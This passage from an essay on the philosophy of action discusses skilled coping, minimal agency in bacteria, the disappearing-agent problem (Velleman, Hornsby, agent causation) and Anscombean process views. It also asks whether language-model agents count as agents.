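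The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports three arguments for explaining such behaviour without mental representations. First, covering every small adjustment would take a huge number of very specific representations, and a lot of processing to use them. Second, philosophers don't agree on what a representation is. They disagree even about the governor on a steam engine, whose spinning weights rise as the engine speeds up and so close the valve. Some think the height of the weights represents the speed, and others see only a mechanism. Third, skilled people have dispositions to respond, and the situation guides them. Rodney Brooks's robots of the 1980s gave this some support by finding their way round cluttered rooms without a central map. Tollon later used skilled coping to argue against the machine-ethics version of the standard account.

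Defenders of the standard theory answer that it never required people to consider their beliefs consciously, as the cook with the sage illustrates. They add that motor schemata, stored routines for movements such as changing gear, handle much of the detail. A driver's intention to turn left activates these routines automatically, so the driver doesn't have to represent each hand movement. The driver also has a destination, and the pianist has agreed to play until midnight, so a full explanation of what they do will mention long-term plans.

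This doesn't show that an intention to play a particular note caused the pianist to play it. But Davidson's test requires only that the event be intentional under *some* description, and "improvising on this tune" is one. Skilled coping is a good argument against the view that action is a series of small decisions, but the standard theory doesn't need that view.

Anthony Chemero has gone further and tried to explain cognition, or at least its basic forms, without representations, as have Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin. If every action fitted such an explanation, the standard theory would be wrong about human beings too. Long-term planning is the main obstacle. A driver can respond to a lorry in view, but when the clerk decides on Monday to clear the disk on Friday, the clerk can't respond to Friday in the same way, because it hasn't happened yet. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio call such cases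 "representation-hungry". Reasoning about abstract ideas, or about what would have happened otherwise, raises the same difficulty, and the radical critics have yet to resolve it convincingly.

### Bacteria

Simple organisms raise a different problem, because they seem to do things but it is implausible that they have beliefs. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) describes a minimal form of agency that doesn't involve representing goals. It defines an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to its own goals or norms, in an environment, and turns this definition into three conditions.

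The first requirement is individuality, which means that the system must mark itself off from its surroundings. A living cell does this by making its own membrane, whereas a desk, a lamp and a pen form a "workplace" only because somebody groups them together.

They call the second interactional asymmetry, meaning that the system must be the source of what it does. This can't simply mean supplying the energy, since a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Nor can we always find the source by measuring which side has more influence. Someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it are subject to almost the same forces on the way down. The difference is that the diver changed the conditions of the interaction by jumping. Barandiaran and his co-authors express this in three equations:

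- dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
- dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
- Δp = H_T(S), where p is among the conditions Q

*S* is the state of the agent, *E* is the state of the environment, and *Q* is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical because changes in the agent and in the environment each depend on both. In the third, the agent's state changes one or more of the conditions, *p*, during some period *T*. For example, when the diver's muscles push off, the condition changes from solid ground to free fall. They concede that this is incomplete, since a modeller often has some choice about whether to treat something as a condition or an ordinary variable.

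The third condition is normativity, which means that the system must regulate its interactions by a norm that it could fail to meet. A planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity. A bacterium can fail, because it has to keep rebuilding itself or it will die. Some surroundings are therefore good or bad for the bacterium itself, whatever an observer wants from it. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases:

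| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The verdict on tremors is about the movements, of course, and doesn't imply that the person is no agent in other respects.

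A hunger striker acts against self-maintenance, so bodily survival can't be the source of every norm. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for this by suggesting that habits and other patterns of behaviour can also sustain themselves and create their own norms. This makes the account more plausible for people, but makes it less clear what counts as failing to maintain oneself.

They did not think the artificial systems of 2009 were genuine agents. In their view, a system that only optimises a function fixed from outside is not a model of agency, and much was "still needed" before anyone could build an artificial agent. But they say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes too far when it takes their account to require metabolism and so to exclude artificial systems. Tomczyk also notes, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, that the three conditions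 do not mention being alive.

*Transforming Agency* (2024) applies the conditions to language models and finds that the models fall "decisively short". People and other machines keep them running, their training measures error by an external standard, and they act in response to prompts. Memory, planning and tools make a model less dependent on prompts, but it still has nothing of its own to maintain. *Transforming Agency* also grants that theories which explain the mind by representations and inferences can comfortably count such systems as agents. A bacterium, by contrast, has its own existence at stake but probably has no beliefs. The standard theory does not require an agent's existence to be at stake, so lacking this does not stop a language-model agent from meeting its conditions.

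If the standard theory covers all agency, its defenders must either find representations in bacteria or deny that bacteria do anything, and both seem forced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests treating it as a theory of one central kind, intentional agency, together with the unintentional actions that depend on it. This is the better choice, but it also limits the standard conception's claim that all action depends on intentional action. A bacterium's swimming is not intentional under any description, so the claim would hold only for creatures that can act intentionally. A proof that the program has no beliefs or desires would then show that it is not an intentional agent, but it might still be an agent of some simpler kind.

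## From 1992: whether the account leaves out the agent

Suppose that the clerk has beliefs and desires, and that together they cause an intention, which makes the clerk's finger press the delete key. According to clause 3 of the mature standard theory, the clerk has then acted and does not have to contribute anything else. Many philosophers find this hard to believe, because the clerk seems to be only a place where one event causes another, and nobody seems to be deleting anything. Philosophers call this the problem of the disappearing agent.

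Melden's fear that desires would make us their victims was an early version of this problem. Roderick Chisholm (1964) avoided it by making the person the first cause. He borrowed an example from Aristotle, in which a staff moves a stone, a hand moves the staff, and a man moves the hand. Some event in the man's brain makes his hand move, and Chisholm held that the man himself causes that event. Thomas Nagel (1986) doubted that any such solution would work. If we look at people from outside, as parts of nature, everything they do seems "part of a larger course of events that no one 'does' but that happens" (quoted in Jennifer Hornsby, *Agency and Alienation*, 2004).

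Velleman and Hornsby both discussed Nagel's picture but drew different conclusions from it. Velleman thought that the standard theory fitted some actions and needed an extra motive to fit the rest. Hornsby, E. J. Lowe and Helen Steward argued that extra motives could not repair the theory, because a world in which only states and events are causes cannot contain agents.

### A motive to play the agent's part

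Harry Frankfurt had pointed out in 1971 that people can object to their own motives. An addict may take a drug because he craves it, while wishing the craving did not move him. Frankfurt thought we identify with a desire when we want it to move us. Gary Watson replied that a person can disown that higher-order desire too.

In "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992), Velleman described a man who meets an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. The friend's remarks provoke him, his replies get sharper, and they part in anger. Later he realises that his grievances had built up over the previous weeks into a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution had made his replies sharper. The man's desires and beliefs caused an intention, which caused what he said, so the case fits the standard theory. But he might well say that it was his resentment speaking, not him.

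Velleman concluded that the theory describes only defective actions and misses "human action par excellence", in which the agent really participates. He didn't want to follow Chisholm in making the agent an irreducible cause, so he looked for a mental state that plays the role we normally attribute to the agent. When people deliberate, they review their motives and decide which to act on. A person can disown any motive that comes up for review, so the motive that plays the agent's role must be one that drives the reviewing itself. Velleman proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. This desire adds its force to whichever motives seem to provide the strongest reasons, and someone who lost it would no longer be deliberating.

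It is hard to see how this desire could both be essential to agency and settle which motive an agent acts on. Perhaps nobody can lose the desire to act for some reason or other and remain an agent, but that desire can't settle a conflict between motives that each supply a reason. A desire to act for the *best* reasons could settle it, but people can lose that desire and still be agents. A clerk who knows that it would be more sensible to ask a colleague first, but no longer cares about being sensible, still acts in deleting the file.

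Mele (2003) made the more basic objection that a desire can play the agent's part only metaphorically, because agents deliberate and decide and desires do neither. Velleman had tried to make the idea literal by comparing agency to digestion. A person digests dinner by containing a digestive system, and in the same way may initiate actions by containing a system that initiates them. The comparison shows how we can credit a whole person with the work of a part. But digestion is a standard example of something that goes on in a person without being an action, so the comparison doesn't explain the difference between the two, which is what Velleman most needed to explain.

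Mele also denied that the agent is missing from Velleman's cases. The man who quarrelled with his friend did take part, though he didn't realise what he was doing. Mele suggested "shrinking agent" as a better name for the problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schlosser (2010) added that Velleman's view implausibly divides human actions into those in which the agent participates and those in which the agent does not. We can describe what goes wrong in the quarrel by naming capacities that the man lacked or failed to use, such as awareness of his motives. This seems the right response to the quarrel, and it fits Mele's view that the standard theory was meant only to explain intentional action in general, not its finest examples.

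Michael Smith replied differently in *Four Objections to the Standard Story of Action (and Four Replies)* (2012). He accepts that something must come between a person's motives and movements, and says that it is the exercise of a capacity for instrumental rationality. This is the capacity to combine a desire for an end with a belief about the means, which Davidson had noticed people can fail to do. But the resentful man exercised this capacity fairly well, since harsh words are an effective way to end a friendship. Smith's addition therefore supplies the ordinary participation that Mele and Schlosser think is enough, but not the full participation that Velleman thinks the man lacked.

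### Hornsby's argument

Hornsby thinks Velleman conceded far too much to the standard theory. In *Agency and Alienation* she asks how a theory with no place for agents could be adequate for people who are depressed, tired or short of self-control. Someone who acts while tired is still a person doing something, and if states and events can't account for that, adding another state won't help.

In *Agency and Actions*, Hornsby (2004) argues for this without denying that actions are events, or that we explain them causally when we give people's reasons. She argues against what she calls an events-based account, which also assumes that saying which events are actions is enough to define the whole of agency, and that all the causal facts about agency concern what causes those events or what they cause.

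She tests the first assumption with people who intentionally do nothing. One decides not to take a chocolate and keeps her arm where it is, another lets the telephone ring, and a third ignores somebody irritating. They all have reasons and do these things intentionally. But although an event might be the person's answering the telephone, no event is the person's letting it ring.

For the second assumption, Hornsby imagines a woman who spoils a show to get revenge on its producer. She might put a sleeping tablet in the star's drink or, if she is in the show herself, not turn up. "She spoiled the show because she wanted revenge" explains both cases in the same way. But if she stayed away, no movement of her body was the spoiling of the show, so the explanation can't mean that her desire caused such a movement. Hornsby concludes that when we explain what people do, we explain why a *person*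 did something, not why an event occurred.

Carolina Sartorio (2009) also argued that the standard theory has trouble with intentional omissions. In her view, an intentional omission is the absence of an action, and the absence of an intention causes it. Randolph Clarke (2010) replied that people who intentionally omit to do something usually have an intention not to do it, and that this intention has effects. For instance, the woman who means to miss the show may turn off her alarm. He also thought that actions and omissions differ enough that a theory of one need not cover the other. His reply also makes Hornsby's cases less damaging to the standard theory, but causal theorists, who treat explanation by reasons as the mark of agency, now need a second causal account for cases in which the reasons explain why nothing happened.

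The central part of Hornsby's argument concerns what agents cause. A driver slams on the brakes and the car stops. The driver caused the car to stop, and she did so by moving her foot. But she did not cause her action, because her action *was* her stopping the car. From here the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An action is somebody's doing something, which usually means bringing about some result.
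2. Agents cause the results of their actions, so an agent's place in a causal story is the place of her actions.
3. The standard theory identifies the driver's action with a movement of her body, such as her foot's going down.
4. A foot's going down is not anybody's doing anything.
5. So the standard theory leaves out actions, and agents along with them.

In Hornsby's words, "In the standard story no-one ever does anything."

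Step 4 is correct, since a foot can go down because somebody else pushes it. But a causal theorist can avoid step 3. Fred Dretske, for example, identified behaviour with a whole process in which an inner state causes a movement. On that view, the driver's moving her foot is her intention's making the foot go down, not the foot's going down. Hornsby would answer that nobody does anything in this process either. Her argument would then no longer depend on confusing two senses of "movement", but on her claim that no process made of states and events could amount to a person's exercising a capacity, which is what causal theorists deny.

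Hornsby supports this claim with a passage from Hume. He observed that the will acts directly only on nerves and "animal spirits", a fluid then thought to run through them, and concluded that we have no power to move our limbs. The conclusion is absurd, and Hornsby thinks Hume reached it because he looked for causes only in a chain of events, where no person appears. In *Agency and Alienation* she adds the case of Jane, who hears a complete neuroscientific account of an arm going up that never mentions a living creature. Jane learns how the arm came to rise, but can't find anybody raising it.

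Jane's difficulty has a simpler explanation, however. A description can leave out a fact even when the things it describes are enough to produce that fact. Someone could learn how every molecule in a kettle was moving without hearing the word "boiling", and might not realise that the water was boiling, even though it was.

Hornsby's own account of raising an arm is causal, but it doesn't break the action into simpler parts. Someone raises an arm intentionally if and only if (i) the person tries to raise it, (ii) in trying, the person exercises a capacity to raise it, and so (iii) the arm rises because the person tries. If a neuroscientist notices the attempt and makes the arm go up, condition (ii) fails. The account therefore easily handles the case of the unseen helper who worked the climber's hand, which causal theorists find hard. But it relies on the notion of exercising a capacity to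 act, which those theorists hoped to explain. Hornsby admits that her account is circular but still thinks it instructive.

### Bratman's policies, Lowe's things and Steward's settling

Bratman, who had added intentions to the standard theory, later added "self-governing policies" to explain how people take a stand on their own motives. Such a policy is about which desires to treat as reasons when deciding what to do. The clerk might have a policy of giving weight to tidiness at work, and of doing so because of that very policy. Bratman thought such policies express the agent's own stand because they help unify a person's life over time.

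Hornsby doubts that many people have the policies Bratman describes. A considerate person need not have a policy of treating other people's feelings as reasons, and if they did have a policy, it would more likely be "Be considerate". She also thinks Bratman is wrong to locate self-determination in these policies, because much of what people do in a day is mundane, and they are not self-determining only when a special policy produces an action.

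Her first objection is not decisive, because a policy might guide people who would never put it into words. Bratman could answer the second by saying that a policy can be in force without intervening, just as Frankfurt's driver guides a coasting car without touching the wheel. But this answer makes the policy look more like a standing capacity of the person than an extra cause of particular actions, and that is closer to Hornsby's view.

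Lowe (2008) rejected the standard theory for a more general reason. He held that events have no causal powers. On his view, when a bomb destroys a bridge, the explosion is only the bomb's exploding, and the bomb has the power to destroy. If he is right, no event causes anything, so adding policies or desires to a list of events would be pointless.

Steward (2012) argues that agents *settle* what their bodies do. Robert Wallace explains in *Agency: Let's Mind What's Fundamental* that she thinks this makes any analysis in terms of events circular. A causal theorist must pick out the inner events that count as the clerk's settling whether the finger goes down, and on Steward's view we can't do that without already using the idea of an agent who settles things. No one has found a definition that excludes deviant causal chains, which gives her argument some support.

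### Agents and acts of will as causes

The traditional alternative is agent causation, which Chisholm, Richard Taylor and Timothy O'Connor have defended. On this view, an event is an action because an agent causes it, and the agent's causing it doesn't reduce to causation by any state or event in the agent. Hornsby thinks Taylor confused actions with their results, since the clerk causes the file to disappear but doesn't cause the deleting. *Agents and their actions* also denies that agents cause their actions. O'Connor avoids this complaint by identifying an action with the agent's *causing* of an event.

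C. D. Broad (1952) asked how such a cause could explain when things happen. The clerk was in the office all morning and pressed the key at 10:15. If the cause was the clerk, and not some change in the clerk, nothing about the cause explains why the key went down then and not earlier. An agent-causalist can sometimes cite a reason, such as a warning about the full disk that appeared at 10:14. But people often have no reason to move at one moment instead of another, as Libet's participants did not. Schurger's model attributes the timing in those cases to fluctuations in the brain, while the agent-causalist can say only that the agent exercised the power at that moment.

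A related objection is that things seem to have their powers because of their properties. Acid dissolves zinc because it is acidic. If the clerk's power to act also depends on what the clerk is like at the time, then a state of the clerk seems to do the causing. In *How Does Agent-Causal Power Work?*, Buckareff examines O'Connor's theory in light of recent work on causal powers and judges it untenable.

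Davidson had objected in "Agency" that "the agent caused it" explains nothing. If the agent's causing of a simple action is a separate event from the action, we need to know whether it is a further action, and we again have to posit mysterious acts of will. If it isn't separate, then saying that the clerk caused the action only repeats that the clerk performed it. Schlosser similarly objects that agent causation doesn't tell us what an agent's control consists in. Agent-causalists can reply that every theory leaves something unexplained, and that nobody has fully explained causation between events either. That is true, but we already need causation between events to understand rain and rust, whereas agent causation adds a second unexplained notion that mostly restates the fact we wanted to understand.

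Carl Ginet and Hugh McCann trace action instead to volitions, which are acts of will such as choosing or trying. On their view, a movement of the body is an action if a volition causes it in the right way. The volition has no cause, and is an act because of what it is like in itself, not its history. Lowe defended both volitions and causation by things.

Gilbert Ryle (1949) made the best-known objection to volitionism, which is that it starts an endless regress of acts of will. Volitionists have a good answer, which is that bodily actions need volitions behind them, but volitions are already acts and need no further volitions.

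This answer leaves volitions unexplained. If an uncaused choice simply occurs in the clerk, it isn't clear why the clerk would control it any more than an uncaused twinge. The agent is again just a place where something happens, so volitionism seems to have the same problem it was supposed to solve. And if volitions are events in the brain, then some brain events have no cause, which few neuroscientists would accept.

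### Two standpoints

Nagel, Christine Korsgaard and Akeel Bilgrami draw a different lesson. They think we can understand agency only from the practical standpoint, which we occupy when we decide what to do. A clerk wondering whether to delete a file has to ask what there is reason to do, and can't just wait to see which desire proves strongest. Someone watching the clerk's brain would find only causes and effects, and on this view no causal theory will explain what exercising agency consists in.

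This dual standpoint view probably goes back to Kant. It fits Wilson and Sehon's view that reason explanations are not causal, and it explains, without adding any new kind of cause, why the agent vanishes from Nagel's picture. But both standpoints concern the same movement of the clerk's finger. If earlier events explain why the finger went down, we still want to know how the clerk controlled it, and critics such as Bishop and Schlosser complain that defenders of the view refuse to answer. Dana Nelkin (2000) argues that the view also commits people to contradictory beliefs about whether they are free.

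Hornsby agrees with Nagel that agents are invisible from the external standpoint. Unlike him, she sees no reason to keep that standpoint as one of two ways of looking at what people do. She holds that anyone who describes people's actions is already describing a world in which people cause things.

### What makes it true that the clerk did it

Defenders of the standard theory accept that the clerk deleted the file and offer an account of what makes this true. When a bomb destroys a bridge, its exploding causes the bridge to collapse, and nobody objects that this explanation leaves out the bomb. In the same way, the clerk's deleting the file may *consist in* the clerk's desires and beliefs causing an intention, which causes and guides the movement of a finger. Mele adds that a human agent is simply a human being who acts, so there is nothing further to find among the causes. Hornsby agrees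 with Mele that this removes some of Velleman's difficulties.

It may also matter whether these states do more than start a movement. *The Disappearing Agent and the Phenomenology of Agency* (2024) points out that in simple versions of the causal theory, mental states start a movement but don't sustain or guide it, which leaves the agent no role in carrying out an intention. In the mature theory, the intention guides the movement throughout.

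Hornsby and *Agents and their actions* both reject the idea that "the agent caused it" is shorthand for something about mental states. But the defence doesn't depend on that idea. Bishop and Clarke have suggested that the concept of an agent's causing something might be impossible to define in terms of events, even if it is never more than events causing other events. Similarly, the word "boiling" doesn't mean anything about molecules, though boiling is a process involving molecules.

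Wallace still finds the defence incomplete and poses a dilemma. If the clerk contributes nothing beyond what certain mental states contribute, it seems that the clerk must either be identical to those states or add something to them. But a person isn't a set of mental states, and adding something would contradict the theory. The dilemma resembles Kim's exclusion argument, with the clerk in place of the desire and the desire in place of the brain state.

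Wallace replies that two things can be non-identical without being wholly separate. A ballet is not the same thing as some dancers moving about, but it isn't an additional event on the stage either. He thinks mental processes constitute a person's agency in this way when they connect properly with the rest of the person's mind. Suppose someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder has to check a knob on the stove. He can reach round a hot pan to do it, but he will do it whether or not he approves. The mental process behind the checking is partly cut off from his other thoughts and desires, and his control is correspondingly weak.

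This explains weak participation without Velleman's special motive. It works less well for the climber. Wallace describes the climber's fear as too simple a cause to involve enough of the climber's mind, but people who run from a fire may also be acting from a simple fear, and they run intentionally.

The two sides disagree about a general premise about causation, that a thing causes something only because some state or event involving that thing causes it. Defenders of the standard theory accept this for both bombs and clerks. Lowe denied it for both. Hornsby allows that it may be true in some areas but denies that it is true of what people do. According to Pasnau (2024), the idea that causes are events was already an entrenched assumption when Chisholm was writing in the early 1960s, so the debate about action began with much of this premise assumed.

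Rejecting the premise would not by itself bring back the agent in the sense that matters. If Lowe was right, the clerk is a cause, but so are the acid, the failing disk and the program, and we still need to know which of them acts. Accepting it removes the clerk from the story only as much as it removes the bomb, so the charge that nobody does anything in the standard theory is too strong. Steward's charge is harder to answer, because causal theorists have yet to say, without relying on the idea of agency, which causal processes amount to somebody doing something.

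The event-causal view remains by far the most widely accepted, partly because philosophers are even less satisfied with its rivals. Hornsby has since come to think that both sides recognize too few kinds of things in the world. She argues in *Actions and Activity* that we can understand human action only as activity or process, which she distinguishes from particular events.

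## From 2008: whether an action is an event with a mental cause

Hornsby's turn from events to activity was part of a wider revival of Anscombe's approach, whose best-known work is Michael Thompson's *Life and Action* (2008). Baril attributes the recent growth of non-causal theories partly to philosophers' rejection of Davidson's view that reasons are mental states. Anscombe's followers reject a different view, which critics call the decompositional view, that an action is a bodily movement plus something else, such as an intention that causes it.

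Clause 4 of the mature standard theory assumes this view. Anscombe helped to found the standard conception, and her followers still connect acting with acting for reasons, so their objection is not to the conception. If they are right, the clerk acts for a reason, but the standard theory is wrong about what acting for a reason is.

### Actions under way

Most of Davidson's examples are of finished actions: somebody flipped a switch or buttered some toast. Thompson thought philosophers should begin with what people *are doing*. If a car hits a woman halfway across a road, she was crossing the road but never crossed it. Similarly, if a fire alarm interrupts the clerk after two files, the clerk was clearing the disk but never cleared it. Linguists call this the imperfective paradox. What the clerk was doing before the alarm can't have been the event of clearing the disk, because no such event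 occurred.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives further reasons to think that actions are processes. A man buttering toast can speed up, take a break, or carry on in another room, but a finished event can't change in these ways. Reasons also seem to fit actions that are still in progress. Anscombe's pumper can say that he is moving the lever because he is pumping water, and that he is pumping because he is poisoning the household. If he says that he *has moved* the lever because he *has poisoned* them, he sounds as if he had promised to move it once they were dead.

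The pumper explains one action by a larger one and doesn't mention a desire or a belief. Thompson regards such explanations as fundamental. A cook breaks an egg because she is making an omelette, and she may already have planned the meal and bought the milk for the same reason. Thompson and others conclude that planning, preparing and cooking are phases of a single activity, and that any line between the intention and the action is largely arbitrary. If so, it is hard to treat the intention as a separate cause of the action. But Davidson describes a man who intends to build a squirrel house and never starts. He is, at most, in a first phase in which nothing happens except that he intends to build it, and that intention looks very much like a mental state.

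Hornsby, in *Basic Activity*, compares ongoing activity to a liquid, since we can ask how much of it there was but not how many. She describes Clare, a runner who sets out with no particular distance in mind. After a quarter of a mile, Clare notices distances marked on the track and decides to do a mile. She runs a mile intentionally, although she was already running when she formed the intention to do so. This is a difficulty for the view that an intention to do something must start the whole action. A causal theorist can answer that Clare's earlier intention to go for a run started her running, and that the new one then took over.

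Davidson had a good argument for believing in events. If Donald buttered the toast in the bathroom at midnight, it follows that Donald buttered the toast. Davidson explained the inference by reading the first sentence as a claim that there was an event *x* with several properties:

- ∃x (Buttering(x) & By(x, Donald) & Object(x, toast) & Location(x, bathroom) & Time(x, midnight))

If an event meets all these conditions, it meets the first three, which amount to Donald's having buttered the toast. The argument supports the existence of finished events, but it doesn't show that what Donald was doing at midnight was one of them. Defenders of processes still disagree about how processes and events are related, including whether a process becomes an event when it ends or was always distinct from the event.

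Even if actions are processes, they could still have mental causes. A house can be burning without ever burning down, and the fire still has a cause. A causal theorist can identify an action with the whole process in which an intention causes and guides a movement, much as Dretske did with behaviour. That process lasts as long as the guidance does, and something can cut it short. The woman was crossing the road, rather than just walking to the middle of it, because an intention to reach the other side was guiding her steps. On this version, Davidson was wrong to identify actions with bodily movements, but mental states are still among the causes of what people do.

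### The argument that there is no smallest action

The standard theory seems to need basic actions, which people don't perform by doing anything else, as the point at which an intention takes hold of the body. Lavin (2012), in *Must There Be Basic Action?*, compares basic action to a "containment wall". On one side of it is a person's reasoning about means and ends, and on the other are events that merely happen. Thompson had already argued that there may be no place to put the wall:

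1. Somebody intentionally pushes a stone along a path from α to ω.
2. The halfway point is β. While pushing the stone to ω, the person is also pushing it to β.
3. The person is pushing it to β *because* he or she is pushing it to ω. If a curtain hid the second half of the path, an onlooker could ask Anscombe's question "Why?" about the first half and get this answer.
4. So pushing the stone to β is itself an intentional action, done for the sake of the whole.
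5. The same reasoning applies to γ, halfway from α to β, and so on without end.
6. So every such action has a smaller action as its first part, and none is basic.

The argument doesn't depend on movement through space. Small (2018), in *Basic Action and Practical Knowledge*, applies it to someone who waits for a bus from noon to 12:07. By 12:02 they have waited for two minutes, and they did so because they were waiting for the bus. Almost everything people do takes time, so almost everything would have parts of this kind.

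Setiya objects to the fourth step. The person pushing the stone may not care whether it passes through β. If so, its passing through β is a foreseen result of the push and not a means to anything. Hornsby adds that the person may have no idea where a randomly chosen point on the path is. To get the stone to the front door, it is enough to know how to push, keep track of where the stone is heading, and recognise the door on arrival.

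Small replies to Setiya that we can't dismiss the first part of a wait as a side effect, like the noise of a gun that a silencer might have removed, because nobody can wait until 12:07 without waiting until 12:02. But Small also explains why the endless parts of the wait are not endless means. Someone who can't make an omelette might learn something from being told to begin by breaking an egg, but would learn nothing from being told to do some of the making and then the rest. Any stretch of time has a first half, whether or not anyone has reasoned about how to fill it. The regress therefore doesn't prove that basic actions are impossible.

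An older regress runs the other way. Knowing that a Gibson is a martini with a cocktail onion doesn't help someone who can't mix a martini. Instructions of the form "do this by doing that" help only a person who can already do *something* without further instructions. Small concludes that there must be basic know-how, and Lavin accepts this too, but both hold that its exercise can still have an order of means and ends.

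### Skilled movements

Setiya, Steward and Berent Enç disagree about much else, but all three think that trained routines control the details of basic action. A typist decides which words to write, and trained routines control the finger movements. On this view, the clerk may type "old" intentionally without intending any particular movement of a finger. The movement has smaller and smaller parts, but below some size the parts are not intended, which is a second reason to reject Thompson's fourth step.

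Small thinks this picture leaves people as spectators of their own actions. Suppose you slam your hand on a table and accidentally knock over the first in a row of dominoes. You knocked the whole row down, but once it started you could only watch. Small thinks tying a shoelace would be too much like this if an intention merely triggered a routine in the fingers. Lavin likens the agent in this picture to a factory owner whose workers carry out his ideas.

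The comparison works against any theory in which the intention starts a routine and then plays no further part, but it works less well against the mature standard theory. A person tying a shoelace can stop halfway, pull the knot tighter, or start again if a loop slips, and nobody can do that with falling dominoes. Small replies that an intention just to tie the lace contains no steps, so it has no information to guide the fingers. But the information could be in the trained routine, as long as the routine responds to the intention. A pianist who decides to play more softly doesn't need a separate intention for each finger. Small is asking for an account of this kind, not claiming to prove that nobody could supply one.

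Small proposes that skill is itself a form of practical reason, with an order of means and ends that differs from the one in deliberation. Lavin gives the example of a skier turning left, who may know no general procedure for turning but still has to choose a particular line on a particular slope. This is a promising way to understand skill, but causal theorists could adopt it too. They would only have to add that the skier's grasp of her line helps guide her skis. Mondaca (2026), in *Acción intencional y saber-cómo*, brings Anscombe's theory to the debate about know-how that Ryle started in 1949.

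### Knowing what one is doing

The idea that people are not spectators of their own actions comes from Anscombe's account of practical knowledge. In *Intention*, she compared a man shopping from a list with a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. If the shopping doesn't match the man's list, the mistake is in what he did, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the mistake is in the list. Anscombe thought people's knowledge of their own intentional actions is like the shopper's list, because they don't get it by observing themselves and it sets the standard for what they do.

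Anscombe borrowed from Aquinas the idea that such knowledge is "the cause of what it understands". Her followers usually take this to mean a formal cause, in Aristotle's sense of whatever makes a thing the kind of thing it is. The pumper's arm movements are an intentional poisoning only because he understands them as one. In Frey's (2023) strong version, an agent's practical self-knowledge *constitutes* the action. On this view, we can't treat the action and the agent's understanding of it as separate things, one causing the other, because without that understanding it would be a different action or none at all.

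Small explains why the knowledge and the action might go together. Suppose someone has filled a kettle and is now warming a teapot. These steps are parts of making tea because the person is taking them in order to make tea. Because of the plan that makes this true, the person also knows what he or she is doing without having to look at the kettle and work it out.

In the standard counterexample, from Davidson, a man pressing hard to make ten carbon copies seems to make them intentionally without knowing that he is succeeding.

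Thompson answers that in ordinary life the man could check the copies. If only five came out, he would make five more, and he would know all along that he was making ten copies, just as the woman in the road knew that she was crossing it. The example is difficult only if he has a single attempt. In that case Thompson compares him to someone buying a lottery ticket, who doesn't win intentionally even if the ticket wins.

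Stathopoulos, in *Knowing Achievements*, finds two hidden premises in Davidson's example. The first is that knowing one is doing certain things, such as winning a race, requires knowing one will succeed. The second is that people can do such things intentionally without knowing they will succeed. Stathopoulos thinks an Anscombean can reasonably deny either. Against the second, perhaps nobody strictly wins a race intentionally, and people only run hard, which they know they are doing, and end up having won. But this fits badly with other outcomes of the same kind, since a boxer who takes a bribe to lose a fight loses it on purpose.

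The lottery comparison also works only because the copier seems to need luck. Shepherd and Carter (2022), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, replace him with someone whose success plainly comes from skill. In the 2003 baseball season, Albert Pujols got a hit in 35.9% of his official attempts, while the average player managed 26.3%. When he swings with superb control and gets a hit, he seems to do so intentionally. But he fails more often than he succeeds, so even if he believes during the swing that he is getting a hit, he doesn't know it. Knowledge requires that one could not easily have been wrong, while an action can be intentional despite a much greater risk of failure.

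Carlotta Pavese has suggested that agents in such cases at least know that they are *likely* to succeed. Shepherd and Carter reply with the example of a basketball player who thinks her shot has a 25% chance of going in when the true figure is 50%. She doesn't know her chances, but she can still score intentionally. They also list everyday examples, such as cracking an egg without letting any run down the side of the bowl. These cases refute the claim that people always know what they are doing intentionally.

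These cases don't refute the weaker claim, which Davidson accepted, that an agent must know what he or she is doing under *some* description. The copier knows that he is pressing hard, and Pujols knows that he is swinging a bat. Small thinks that the actions an agent is unsure of depend on the ones he knows he is doing, since the copier makes copies *by* pressing. Setiya offers a possible exception, a man recovering from paralysis who tries to clench his fist and succeeds, though he had no confidence that he would. Small replies that such cases are exceptions in the way that albino ravens are exceptions to the rule that ravens are black. This seems fair, because a person who never knew what he or she was doing until afterwards would hardly be acting at all.

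### What causal theorists can keep

The weaker claim does not by itself favour Anscombe over the causal theory. Velleman and Setiya both give self-knowledge a central place in their accounts of action, and both explain action partly by its mental causes. Sarah Paul has proposed that people can infer what they are doing from their intentions, which they know and usually carry out, and that they make this inference too quickly to notice it. Critics object that this makes people's knowledge of their own actions too much like their knowledge of other people's. But a causal theorist can explain the shopping list without accepting Paul's proposal. An intention has content that the world may fail to match, and when a person's behaviour doesn't match it, it is natural to correct the behaviour rather than the intention. In the same way, a shopping list can set the standard for what goes into the basket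 and also be one of the causes of what goes in.

To resist this, an Anscombean has to show that no cause could set the standard. The arguments about processes and basic action don't establish that. Non-causal theories also have the gap Baril noticed, because saying that the agent's understanding makes the movements a case of crossing a road doesn't yet explain how the agent controls them.

Causal theorists have nevertheless become less ambitious. Setiya has defended a version that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts with action of a more general kind, rather than mere movements, and uses mental causes to explain what makes some of it intentional. This version avoids the complaint against decomposition by giving up clause 4. It also no longer aims to explain, without relying on the idea of action, how the clerk's deleting the file differs from the disk's failing,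 though Davidson never promised such an explanation.

### What an Anscombean would look for in a machine

An Anscombean would first look for an activity under way, in which the language-model agent lists the folders, picks a file and deletes it *because* it is clearing the disk, rather than for an inner state that triggers the delete command. If somebody cut the power after the second step, it would still have to be true that the agent was clearing the disk, and true because of the agent's own grasp of how the steps fit together. It would not be enough that a manager could describe the steps as disk-clearing, since the manager could also describe a thermostat's behaviour by its purpose.

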